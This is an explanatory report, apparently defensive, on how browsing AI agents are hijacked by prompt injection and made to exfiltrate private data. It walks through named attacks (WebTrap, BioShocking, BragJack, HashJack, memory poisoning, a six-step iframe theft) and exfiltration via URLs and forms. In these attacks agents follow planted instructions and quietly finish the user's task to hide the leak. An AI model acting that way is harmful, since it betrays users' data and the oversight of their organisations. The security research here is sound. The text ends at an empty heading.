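# Data exfiltration and regulatory non-compliance caused by a compromised autonomous browsing agent

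## What a browsing agent is and why a hijack carries the user's authority

A browsing agent is an AI system that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates to carry out a user's task. The user writes a request in ordinary language, such as to book a trip or compare several firms' prices, and a large language model (LLM), a program trained to predict text, chooses the steps. Many of these agents work on websites where the user has already signed in, because email, customer records and company accounts require it. An outsider who takes control of such an agent can act with the user's access without needing their password. The outsider can have the agent read private data and send it somewhere the outsider can read it, which security specialists call exfiltration, or take actions that put the user's employer in breach of the law.

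A compromised, or hijacked, agent pursues an attacker's goals instead of its user's, or in addition to them. An agent that pursues both can complete the user's task while leaking data, and the user may not notice.

### The agent's loop

A chatbot only answers in text, while a browsing agent works in a loop that *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025) calls sense-plan-act. The agent observes the state of a page, reasons about the next step, performs an action such as clicking a button, and then observes the resulting page. According to *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), a paper on timing flaws in these systems, the loop ends when the task is complete, when the agent cannot make progress, or when it decides to stop.

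The agent's software observes a page in two main ways. It can extract the document object model (DOM), the tree of elements and text that a browser builds from a page's code, and pass it to the model as text, or it can take a screenshot for a vision model to interpret. Some agents do both. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a text-based design in which the software numbers the elements on the page, so that a sign-in button might be item 7, and the model acts on an element by giving its number. The surrounding software reads the model's reply and performs the operation, which may be to open an address, extract content, enter text or submit a form.

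The agent also keeps a record of the user's instructions, its own observations and its responses at each step, which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the interaction history in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*. The agent needs this history to compare two suppliers, for example, because it has to remember the first price while it reads the second. But the history remains when the agent changes sites, so anything it read on one site can still affect what it types on the next.

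### In the user's browser, in an extension, or on a server

*Site Isolation is Dead*, by Lee, Keum and colleagues, uses "agentic browser" only for a browser with a built-in agent, and "agentic extension" for an agent the user adds to an existing browser. This report uses "agentic browser" for both, as is common elsewhere. In the products they examined, a task panel takes the user's request, a background process turns it into queries for an LLM service, and the service returns operations for the browser to perform. Perplexity's Comet is a complete browser with a built-in agent. Anthropic's Claude in Chrome is an extension, with more than seven million downloads according to the newsletter article *Open Sesame*.

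Products move between these forms quickly. OpenAI closed its Atlas browser in the summer of 2026, about ten months after launch (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year*). Some of its agent features moved to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes* (2026). By October, ChatGPT's Work mode could fill in forms, send messages and download files in a user's open Chrome tabs, while its Chat mode could only read those tabs (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages*).

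Other agents drive a separate browser. *GapLeak* (2026) describes one of them, the open-source Browser Use, as a desktop application that launches and controls its own browser instance. Such a browser can run on the user's machine or a remote server, with or without a visible window.

What an attacker can reach by hijacking an agent depends on which accounts its browser is signed in to. A fresh browser on a remote server starts with no sign-ins, so the attacker can reach only the accounts that the user has opened for the task. An agent in the user's everyday browser can act in any account the user has left signed in. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven agentic browsers in January and February 2026 and found that every agent saw pages as the signed-in user saw them, although Atlas's Agent Mode did so only after the user had switched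 it to a "logged in" state, a setting that then persisted. The security company Trail of Bits concluded in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) that, without proper isolation, an attacker can use the agent to compromise any data or service that the user's browser can reach.

### Session cookies, origins and two open tabs

Browsers and websites communicate over HTTP, a protocol that by itself carries almost no information from one request to the next. After checking a password, a site therefore uses a session cookie to recognise the same visitor in later requests. *Cookies* (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2026), the draft of a revised internet standard, describes how the server sends the browser a short string, the "session identifier", which the browser returns with later requests so that the server can look up the session. Until the session ends, the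 browser attaches the cookie automatically, and the server accepts it in place of the password.

A browser holds cookies and pages from many sites at once, so it needs a rule for keeping them apart. That rule is based on the origin, which *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011) defines roughly as the combination of scheme (such as http or https), host name and port number. If any of the three differs, the origins differ, so the unencrypted (http) and encrypted (https) versions of a page belong to separate origins.

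Suppose an employee of a health insurer has the claims system open in one tab and a supplier's website in another. Both pages run scripts, small programs that the browser downloads and executes. Without restrictions, a script on the supplier's page could read members' records from the claims tab. The same-origin policy prevents this by having the browser refuse a script's request for data unless the script and the data have the same origin. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, a page *w* has the origin *o(w)* = (scheme, host, port), and a script on page *k* may read data belonging to page *s* only if *o(k)* = *o(s)*.

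As Barth explains, the policy generally forbids a page to read from another origin but lets it send information there, because a browser that blocked all such requests could not follow links. The supplier's page can therefore submit a form to almost any address, but it has none of the insurer's data to include.

That protection is based on the assumption that only a person carries data between tabs. In a standard browser, someone has to copy an account number from one page and paste it into the next, according to the University of Washington's account of Roesner and Kohlbrenner's work. Wang and colleagues count such copying as authorised because the user knowingly performs the transfer. An agent moves the data itself. It reads the claims tab with the user's access, not as a script from the supplier's origin, so the browser's check on scripts does not apply.

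A browser also cannot forbid agents to cross from one origin to another without breaking ordinary tasks. Lee and colleagues describe a user who has a news article open in one tab and Gmail in another, and asks the agent to email a summary of the article. The agent has to read from one site and write to the other.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text or images from an untrusted source that a model takes as instructions. Someone with access to the system can type it in directly. In an indirect injection, it sits in content that the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a document. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it. The model may follow that line even though the candidate has no access to the system.

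The author, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the weakness to an older one, SQL injection. SQL is a language for querying databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into an ordinary field on a website, such as a search box, and the database runs it. Developers can reliably prevent this by sending their own command and the user's entry to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the entry as a command.

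An LLM has no equivalent separation between instructions and data. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, the history and the page's text in one stream, and predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from everything before it. Developers can mark the page's text as data, train the model to prioritise its real instructions, or run a detector over the input. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction that the technology lacks, and concludes that developers may never fully mitigate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. This conclusion gives little indication of how often injections succeed, because a model could refuse almost all of them and still lack the kind of boundary that protects a database.

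Browsing agents are especially exposed to this problem because they read so much text written by strangers. *The Verifiable Action Card* points out that a web page is both where the agent acts and an input to its reasoning, so any text in the DOM may carry instructions. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, written for Google's Chrome security team in December 2025, Parker called indirect prompt injection the primary new threat facing all agentic browsers.

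It also undoes the separation between the two tabs. The supplier's script cannot read the claims system, but the agent can, and it may follow an instruction on the supplier's page to do so. Wang and colleagues compare such injected text to a "script" that the agent executes. Roesner and Kohlbrenner argue that when an agent has access across origins, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. That resistance varies with the wording of the attack, whereas the browser applies its rule the same way every time.

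### The confused deputy

Security researchers had a name for this kind of failure long before LLMs. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The company had also given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler wrote over it, losing the billing information.

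The customer had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to specify that this write should use the customer's authority and the statistics its own. Hardy observes that the code for the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong later, when the compiler received its extra permission. Something similar happens when a company adds an agent to a browser with open sessions. The websites have not changed, and the agent may work as its makers intended, but text on a page can now make the agent act with the user's authority.

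*The Verifiable Action Card* calls the agentic browser a "textbook confused deputy". The term fits well because the hostile page specifies which records to fetch and where to put them, while the browser supplies the authority to do so. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it, so that a customer could pass the compiler only files the customer was entitled to write. But David C doubts that any such repair exists for an LLM, which he describes as an "inherently confusable" deputy. He advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, since they cannot rule one out.

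The websites involved are unlikely to catch the confusion themselves. Bingler and colleagues describe cookies as a form of "ambient authority" because the browser attaches them to a request even when somebody else chose the request's target. Attackers exploited this well before agents existed. In cross-site request forgery, a malicious page causes the browser to send a request to another site along with the user's cookie. Sites can defend against this with the "SameSite" cookie setting, which in its strict mode tells the browser to withhold the cookie when a different site started the request. This does little against a hijacked agent, because when the agent switches to the claims tab and clicks a menu there, the request starts within the claims system, just as it would if the employee had clicked.

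The server then receives a valid cookie from the employee's usual browser, and nothing in the cookie shows whether a person or an agent caused the request. According to an article from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, the agent has no credentials of its own, so there is no anomalous login to set off an alert, "just a legitimate identity moving fast". The speed and volume of the requests may still look odd, even though the identity looks normal.

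### An invented incident

The following case is invented, as are the insurer and everyone in it, and it serves as the running example from here on.

A health insurer listed in New York lets its staff use a browsing agent in their ordinary, signed-in browsers. On Monday morning, a claims handler asks the agent to compare several suppliers' websites. One page contains an indirect prompt injection, and the agent follows it. At 09:10, it uses the handler's open session to collect the names and diagnoses of 1,200 members from the claims system, 600 in Spain and 600 in one US state, and sends them to a form on an outside website. The insurer's security team confirms the exfiltration at 15:00 on Tuesday, 29 hours and 50 minutes later.

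In the invented case, the claims system answers requests that carry the handler's valid cookie, and the outside website accepts a type of form submission that browsers allow between any two origins. Nobody steals a password or breaks into a server. The handler asked only for a comparison of suppliers, but the claims system's access log lists all 1,200 records as accessed by the handler's account.

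## How outside content takes control of the agent

An attacker hijacks a browsing agent through what it reads by putting instructions where the agent will find them. In the invented incident, the instructions are on a supplier's website, and the claims handler only asks for a comparison. Other entry points differ in where the attacker needs write access and how much the user has to do.

### Pages, links and comments

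An attacker can write anything on a page they own, but must then get the agent to visit it. The user may send the agent there, or the agent may find the page during a broader task. The attacker's instructions can be in plain view or hidden, for example in text the same colour as its background. The agent can often still read hidden text, because its software may extract the words from the page's code regardless of how they look on screen. Brave, which makes a competing browser, reported weaknesses of this kind in two agentic browsers, Comet and Fellou. According to Search Engine Journal's *Brave Reveals Systemic Security Issues In AI Browsers*, the browsers carried out hidden instructions as if the user had given them.

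Some attackers don't need to put anything on a website, because the link itself carries the instruction. In HashJack, discovered by the security company Cato Networks, the instruction is in the fragment, the part of a web address that normally points to a place within a page. The link opens a genuine, unaltered site, and the attack requires only that the user open it and use the browser's assistant there. Ynetnews' *Researchers uncover flaw letting hackers hijack AI browser assistants via legitimate websites* lists Gemini, Copilot and Comet among the affected assistants. CometJacking uses a different part of the address to direct Comet to its own memory and to connected services such as email and calendar. According to the account that Schneier quotes in *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers*, the attacker only has to expose the user to the link.

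Sites that publish comments, reviews or posts let strangers write on pages that the user has good reason to trust. Brave demonstrated this with a Reddit comment behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it. SlashGear's *AI Browsers Face A New Kind Of Attack* reports that when a user asked Comet to summarise the page, the agent went to the user's email and sent messages to an outside server. The attacker only needed to be able to post a comment on Reddit, so a company that blocks its agents from disreputable sites would not have stopped this attack.

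### Emails, documents and images

Email lets an attacker reach the agent without waiting for it to visit a page, since anyone who knows the user's address can put text in the inbox. Zenity Labs, a security research group, demonstrated such attacks at the Black Hat USA conference in 2026 on Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Copilot in Edge. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reports that an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post was enough, and that the victim never clicked anything. The usual term for such attacks, "zero-click", can mislead because the agent still has to read the message, as it would if the user asked it to sort the inbox or prepare for tomorrow's meetings.

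One of Zenity's attacks on Claude in Chrome took over a victim's accounts on several platforms, according to SecurityWeek. Zenity reported its Atlas findings to OpenAI in January 2026, and OpenAI acknowledged them. SecurityWeek considered the attack hard to patch because it relies on the product's basic function of reading web content and acting on it across signed-in sites.

An attacker can use documents in much the same way, but has to supply the file or have permission to edit it. *WebTrap* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a public code repository. An outside contributor can submit changes to the instruction files that coding agents load at the start of every task, but cannot see the private files on the machine where the agent runs.

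Many agents work from screenshots, and eWeek's *ChatGPT Atlas Vulnerability Turns AI Browser Into Weapon* reports that Brave also found ways to plant commands in them. The attacker has to control a picture or some other visible part of a page, which an agent that takes screenshots as part of its loop will capture without any action by the user. A filter that checks only the page's text would miss words that exist only as pixels.

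### Memory that outlasts the session

Some agents save facts and preferences for later sessions. In an attack known as memory poisoning, an agent saves something an attacker wrote, and the injection can take effect long after the agent has left the page. Forcepoint X-Labs, a security research team, published a threat model for this attack in August 2026. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* explains that hidden text on a page becomes a "fact" that the agent retrieves and trusts in unrelated tasks weeks later.

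The attacker therefore needs to reach the agent only once. The user does nothing unusual in the later session, and may have no malicious page open when the agent acts. The cause is also harder to find, because the malicious text may not appear in anything the agent read that day.

Stored text can also spread to other devices. eWeek describes an attack on Atlas that exploited cross-site request forgery. The contamination followed the user's account to other devices and browsers, which made it hard to remove. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) includes poisoned memory among the four attacks on agents that separate research teams published within ten days in July 2026.

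### Why a model takes a page's text for an instruction

Wherever the text enters, it reaches the model in the same stream as the user's request. Developers use special markers to label the parts of that stream as the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's reasoning and replies, or the output of tools, which includes web pages. Training is supposed to teach the model to rank these roles and to treat tool output as information, never as instructions.

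Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that this defence fails because of role confusion, in which models infer who is speaking from how a text sounds and give its label too little weight. A command on a web page works when it sounds like something the user would write.

To measure which role a model assigns to text, the researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers of five different roles. They trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes each token. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct markers in place, the classifier gave the model's reasoning an average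 probability of 85% of being reasoning, and with all markers removed, 83%. When the researchers marked the whole conversation as user text, the figure was still 85%, although it should have been near zero if the model relied on the markers. They found the same pattern for web content. In three models, text in a user's style registered as 79% to 88% "user" even inside the marker for tool output.

Ye and colleagues also tested whether this confusion changes what an agent does. They gave an agent a file of secrets and asked it to summarise a web page that contained an instruction to upload the file. Ordinary injections succeeded in 26% of attempts on gpt-oss-20b and in 0% to 2% on every other model. When the researchers added forged text in the style of the model's own reasoning, success rose to between 56% and 70%. When they reworded the forged reasoning in a different style but kept its argument,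 its average success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

The rewording experiment is the best evidence that style causes the failure, because little besides the style changed. A further test of 1,000 exfiltration attempts provides weaker evidence. Attempts succeeded 2% of the time when measured confusion was lowest and 70% of the time when it was highest, but attempts that confuse a model more may also differ in other ways.

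The low success of ordinary injections has two possible explanations. The models might correctly recognise a web page as outside content, in which case they should also resist unfamiliar attacks. Or they might have learned to spot common attacks, so a new wording could get through. Ye and colleagues favour the second explanation, and the jump in success with forged reasoning supports it. They attacked gpt-oss, o4-mini and members of the GPT-5 family, so the exact rates may not hold for later models.

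### WebTrap and the completed task

An attack that makes the agent abandon its task risks discovery, because the user gets no result and may investigate. WebTrap, first released in May 2026, avoids this by diverting the agent partway through a long task and then sending it back to finish.

The attacker plants three pieces of text along the agent's likely route before the task begins. The first, the "Lure", is a plausible navigation hint that leads towards the second and does not mention the attacker's goal. The second, the "Inertia" trap, presents that goal as something the agent must complete before it can continue the user's task, but its only instruction is to keep navigating. The third, the "Payload", is on a page with a link to a restricted area, such as a service where the user is signed in. Its instructions are to enter that area, carry out the attacker's goal, then return and resume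 the user's task. By this point the agent has followed two consistent instructions, so the harmful one looks like the next step in the same procedure.

The attacker needs to know what kind of task the agent performs, but not the user's exact request, the model or its defences. All three texts imitate system instructions and include reasons drawn from the surrounding page. In one test, the attack success rate fell from 67% to 50% without this tailoring. This is consistent with the idea that models treat official-sounding text as authoritative.

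Liu and colleagues tested the attack, WebTrap, on a simulated travel website linked to simplified versions of Reddit and GitLab, a code-storage service. On ten-step tasks, an agent using the model DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus completed the attacker's goal in 16 of 24 GitLab cases and 14 of 18 Reddit cases. WebTrap's lead on GitLab was small, as the best older attack succeeded in 14 of 24 cases. WebTrap's advantage was concealment, because the agent completed both the attacker's goal and the user's task in 48% of 126 ten-step runs, compared with 17% for the best older attack.

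The researchers repeated the ten-step GitLab test with seven other models, some with one attempt per case and some with three. A best-of-three figure counts a case as a success if any attempt works, so the two columns below are not comparable.

| Model | Attack success, one attempt | Attack success, best of three |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 67% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 38% | not reported |
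| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21% | not reported |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17% | not reported |
| GLM-4.5-Air | not reported | 92% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | not reported | 92% |
| Kimi K2 | not reported | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | not reported | 50% |

The list includes small, inexpensive models, which companies use in agents, but none of the most capable ones. The concealment also seems to have worked less well on some of them. Under attack, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini finished the user's task in only 17% of cases, against 75% for DeepSeek, although they might have failed some of those tasks even without the attack. The tests assume that the agent reaches the first trap, which the researchers placed on the page the agent visited most often during user tasks.

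A completed task hides the attack because most users check only the result. If the agent in the invented incident also delivered its comparison of suppliers, the claims handler would have no reason to look at what else it did. A reviewer who checks steps individually can also miss the hijack. Liu and colleagues used a language model to label each step as compromised or not, and had people check 200 of its labels. The model had missed eight compromised steps. Five of these came after the agent had achieved the attacker's goal and was returning to the user's task, and they looked like ordinary navigation. The model had flagged an earlier step in each of those five runs, so a reviewer who looked at the whole run could still have caught the hijack.

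Long tasks seem to make it easier for outside content to take control of an agent. As the researchers lengthened the record of an agent's previous steps, the agent became more likely to continue along its current path, right or wrong. It also became more likely to judge any path mistaken, which may explain why it accepts a late instruction to change course. The defences they tried also interfered with users' tasks. Filters that removed suspicious passages cut the attacks' success rate on the GitLab tasks from 67% to 4%, but the share of user tasks completed fell from 75% to between 50% and 58%. In a version of the test that used folders and files, the same filters stopped every attack, but the agent completed none of the user tasks.

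### BioShocking and the fictional frame

WebTrap disguises the attacker's goal as part of the user's work, while BioShocking, a technique from the security company LayerX, disguises it as part of a game. The name refers to *BioShock*, a video game whose main character is manipulated into accepting a false reality. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* dates the technique's disclosure to 24 June 2026.

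LayerX built a web page with a puzzle that rewards deliberately wrong answers. The user has to open the page and ask the agent to win the game, which is more than most of the other attacks require. Once the agent has learned that wrong answers are acceptable, the game sends it to copy text from another page, which is the user's code repository at work. In the test, the agent copied login credentials from a test file in the repository and submitted them to finish the game. All six products that LayerX tried did this: Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark Browser, Sigma Browser and Claude in Chrome. LayerX doesn't report the number of attempts, so the result shows that each product could fail in this way but not how often.

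According to LayerX, the agents applied the game's logic and stopped applying their safety rules. The Hacker News (2026) instead attributes the failure to the page and the user's instructions arriving in a single stream of text. Labelling the source of each instruction more clearly might not be enough here, because the user asked the agent to win, and following the page's rules was part of winning. The agent also had to recognise that the user's request to play a game didn't cover copying credentials from a work account.

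LayerX reported the problem to Perplexity on 20 October 2025, to OpenAI and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma on 30 October, and to Anthropic on 26 January 2026. Its table of responses lists only OpenAI as having fixed the flaw, in a browser OpenAI has since closed. LayerX lists Perplexity's case as "closed / ignored" and Anthropic's as "patch failed", and says the other three companies did not respond. These descriptions are LayerX's own, and it does not explain how it tested Anthropic's patch.

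### BragJack and the malicious extension

Gal Weizman of the company Forever Security showed in September 2026 that a malicious browser extension could take over the built-in AI of five products: Gemini Live in Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. In this attack, called BragJack, the attacker does not have to fool the model with anything on a page.

*One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in all five, the browser component that carries out the model's commands accepts them from a single trusted web page, which belongs to the vendor. Weizman's extension put its own code into that page and sent commands as if it were the vendor. It needed two common permissions: one to change web pages, which ad blockers also use, and one to change network traffic.

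Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, calls this method "Prompt Forcing" to distinguish it from prompt injection. A model that refused every instruction on every web page would still be exposed, because the attacker's instructions arrive through the same channel as the vendor's own. The difficult part for the attacker is getting the extension into the victim's browser. After that, the user has to do little or nothing. The Hacker News mentions a single click, while Forever Security's table of results lists all five attacks as needing none.

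In Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome, the extension could direct the agent to act for the attacker. In Chrome, it could not direct the agent but could read files on the computer and switch on the camera and microphone. The consequences were worst in Comet, where the extension could also read local files and the browsing history. Forever Security demonstrated these attacks itself and did not report any by criminals.

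Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January 2026, before Weizman published it, and Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw on 2 July. The official severity scores are 8.8 out of 10 for Chrome and 4.2 for Edge. The findings on Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome are not in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities and rest on Forever Security's account. All five vendors paid Forever Security a reward, from $600 for Claude in Chrome to $7,000 each for Chrome and Comet, but Trent mentions patches only from Google and Microsoft.

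Claude in Chrome had a similar weakness before BragJack. LayerX found that the extension accepted messages from any script running on a trusted site without checking who had put the script there, so another extension could give Claude orders. LayerX calls Anthropic's fix partial and says the flaw remained exploitable.

A malicious browser extension can also take control of an agent outside the browser. *ThisBash Escape*, published by Weizman in November 2026, showed that an extension in control of the Claude website could use the Dispatch feature to run code through Claude's desktop application, even on a different computer, if both used the same Claude account. An employee who signed in to a personal account on a work laptop could therefore expose that laptop to a malicious extension in a browser at home. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman warns that other Claude features also let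 a website direct an agent on the user's machine.

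## How a hijacked agent reaches private data and sends it out

To leak data, a hijacked agent needs access to the data and an exfiltration channel, which is a way to send it somewhere the attacker can read it. Browsing agents usually have both, because users want them to read signed-in pages, open links, fill in forms and send messages.

### What the agent can read

Signed-in websites are the largest source of private data. Trail of Bits found that agentic browsers automatically reuse the user's cookies when the agent requests a page. An injection on one site can therefore make the agent load a page from another service, even if the user never opened that service during the task. In one demonstration, the agent loaded such a page, read the user's name from the greeting and sent it out. The same steps would work for more sensitive data on any page the session can open.

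A hijacked agent can infer private facts that no page states. Trail of Bits had an agent search for nearby restaurants, find the city that appeared most often in the results, and send its name to an outside address. The search engine had tailored the results to the user, so the agent could work out roughly where the user was.

The agent's interaction history may also still contain private details from an earlier site. In tests by Wang and colleagues, an injection on a second site could extract these details without the agent having to return to the first.

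A browser can open files on the user's computer as well as websites. A standard browser opens these files only when the user asks, but an agent decides for itself whether a task requires opening them. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes an attack on Comet that began with a calendar invitation. The user asked Comet to accept the meeting, and text in the invitation sent the agent to the attacker's website. Instructions there led it through the computer's folders to a file of dummy credentials, which it read and sent out. In one version of the attack, Comet displayed a warning after the data had left. In another version, which ran in the background, it displayed no warning.

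Zenity Labs refined the invitation over repeated trials with its own accounts, so the demonstration does not show how often a first attempt would work. But a real attacker could rehearse the same way and then use the finished invitation once. Perplexity rated the problem critical and blocked the agent's access to local files. Zenity Labs confirmed on 13 February 2026 that the block worked.

Password managers can give an attacker access to more than the accounts open at the time. According to CyberScoop, a similar attack let Comet take over a password manager if the user was already signed in to it. The agent could extract secrets or change passwords and settings while the user saw only harmless output. Zenity (2026) named 1Password among the services involved, and CyberScoop reports that Perplexity issued a fix in February 2026. Ordinary work accounts can also hold credentials, as the code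 repository in the BioShocking test did.

### Seven products and the animals Alice likes

In the most systematic comparison of what agents can read, Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington tested Brave Leo AI, ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude in Chrome, Microsoft Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode and Perplexity Comet. They tested Atlas with and without Agent Mode, which lets the agent operate pages.

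The researchers built small web pages on two domains, each stating that Alice liked certain animals. One page mentioned cats and contained an iframe, a frame that displays a second page inside the first, as many advertisements do. The second page mentioned horses. The researchers opened the outer page and asked the agent which animals Alice liked. If the answer included horses, the agent had read the frame. On another page, they put one animal in hidden text and another far down the page, and made a third depend on a cookie. To test whether agents could read what a user had typed, they filled in an ordinary text field and a password field and asked the agent what was in them.

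Roesner and Kohlbrenner recorded a behaviour as present if they saw it once, and as absent only after at least three attempts in new chats failed to produce it. A "no" in the table below therefore means the agent did not show the behaviour in those attempts, though it might still be capable of it.

| Product | Reads a frame from another origin | Reads another origin's tab | Reads typed text | Reads a masked password | Types text at the user's request |
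|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No | No |
| Atlas | No | Through chat memory | Yes | No | With permission |
| Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | No | Yes |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No | No |
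| Comet | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |

The products differed in what they could read. Copilot read other tabs freely but seemed not to detect frames within a page, while Comet read frames but not tabs from another origin. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude in Chrome could read passwords that the screen showed only as dots. According to Claude's output, it had used a tool that reads the DOM, where the password is stored as plain text, although an agent's account of its own workings is not always reliable.

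Some of these limits are built into the software. Firefox's agent received only the text of the outer page, and only after the user clicked a "Summarize page" button, so an injection could not make it read anything else. Other limits may come from the model's training, in which case a cleverer injection might get past them. The tests did not always show whether a limit came from the software or from the training.

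Chat history also carried over from one site to another. Near the end of the experiments, the researchers asked Comet which animals Alice liked, and it named seven from earlier pages and conversations. Atlas and Gemini also used past chats in new tabs, though not always accurately.

Claude in Chrome was the only product that would write its own JavaScript and run it in a page, including inside a frame from another origin. It could do this because it is an extension with permission to change every site. The researchers used this ability to show that a frame could get Claude to alter the page around it. However, they had no working injection for the demonstration, and Claude acted only after the user confirmed the step.

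### The six-step attack on Atlas

Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out a complete theft of data between origins on Atlas in Agent Mode. It had six steps:

1. The user opens the attacker's page.
2. That page loads a page from another origin in an iframe.
3. The user asks the agent to summarise what is on the screen.
4. The agent reads both pages and follows the attacker's hidden instructions.
5. The agent types its summary, including the text from the frame, into a form on the attacker's page.
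6. The form submits itself and delivers the text to the attacker's server.

The browser enforced its same-origin policy throughout, but once the agent typed the text into the attacker's form, the text was part of the attacker's page.

The attack works only if the target site lets other sites display it in a frame and allows the browser to send its cookies when framed. Without the cookies, the frame shows a signed-out page. Modern sites usually restrict one or both, so frames seldom contain anything secret. The reverse attack avoids both requirements. A malicious frame, such as an advertisement, sits inside a page where the user is signed in, and the agent copies the page's contents into the frame. The researchers showed that this version also worked on Atlas. It requires the sensitive site to carry outside content, which a news site or webmail service is more likely to do than an insurer's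 claims system.

A third version works without a frame, because an agent that can read several tabs can carry data between them. The invented incident most resembles this version, since the claims system and the supplier's site are on separate pages.

Chrome with Gemini in its Auto Browse mode, Claude in Chrome and Comet also met the preconditions for the attack, because each could read a frame from another origin and type into a page. The researchers did not find an injection that worked on these three. In a simple test, they asked each agent to follow instructions they had put on a page. Atlas in Agent Mode complied, while the other three refused. These results are weak evidence that the three were safe, because the researchers did not try to write sophisticated injections, and other teams have hijacked both Comet and Claude in Chrome.

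The researchers informed all seven companies more than 60 days before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent what the paper calls thoughtful responses. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. Anthropic, Perplexity and Firefox's developers had not replied when the paper appeared. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's FAQ, updated in April 2026, lists Firefox both among those who declined the report and among those who had not replied.

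OpenAI's reply reflects a disagreement with Roesner and Kohlbrenner about where the fault lies. If the fault is the injection, a report without a strong injection shows little. Roesner and Kohlbrenner assume that some injections will succeed and examine what the browser does to contain the damage. Atlas did very little. Their results therefore describe the design of the products in early 2026 and do not estimate how often such an attack would succeed.

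An agent can leak data between origins even when nobody is attacking it. Wang and colleagues asked BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, to summarise a page that contained a frame from another site and to write the summary into a text box on the page. It copied the frame's private data into the box in every run. The setup made this likely, since a summary of everything visible includes the frame. The researchers saw no leaks when they used two separate pages and no injection.

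### Data in a web address

The simplest way to exfiltrate private data is to have the agent add it to the end of a web address and open that address. The server there records the request, including the data. Trail of Bits used this method to extract the contents of a chat, and Zenity Labs used it for the local file. The attacker needs only a server that keeps a log and an agent that can open addresses the attacker chooses.

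Browsers open pages constantly, so the request looks like ordinary browsing. Most websites also use encryption, which hides everything in the address after the host name from anyone watching the network. Unless the company decrypts its employees' traffic, its monitoring tools can record which site a browser contacted but not the rest of the address.

The length of an address limits how much data this channel can carry per request. Many web servers reject addresses longer than about 8,000 characters, which is enough for a password or an email. At 50 characters per person, the names and diagnoses of 1,200 people would take 60,000 characters, so an attacker would have to split them across several requests.

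### Submitted forms

A form can send far more data in one request than a URL can, because the data travels in the body of the request. The agent must be able to fill in the form, and the attacker must be able to read the answers. In the Washington attack the form was on the attacker's own page, but it could also be on a public service such as Google Forms. In that case the data goes to a Google domain, which many companies allow and few would find suspicious.

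Wang and colleagues used SOPBench, a set of imitation websites containing made-up private data, to measure how readily agents leak data through this channel. The user first has the agent handle private data on one page, then gives it a harmless task on a second page that contains an injection. A run counts as a leak only if the agent writes exactly the data the attacker wanted.

BrowserOS running GPT-5.4 leaked data from an insurance page to an imitation Google Form in every run. Comet did the same in all nine runs, three with each of three models, and Atlas did in two of three. The destination made a large difference. With an imitation Reddit page as the destination, BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 had a leak rate of 7% for insurance data, which rose to 53% after an automated search improved the wording of the injection.

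One likely reason is that the attacker controls an entire form but only one post or comment on Reddit. People also expect to enter personal details in a form, so a request for them looks less out of place there. In these tests, the agent has already read the private data at the user's request, so the injection only has to make it send the data out. In Trail of Bits' demonstration with the name in the greeting, the injection also made the agent fetch the data.

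### Messages from the user's own account

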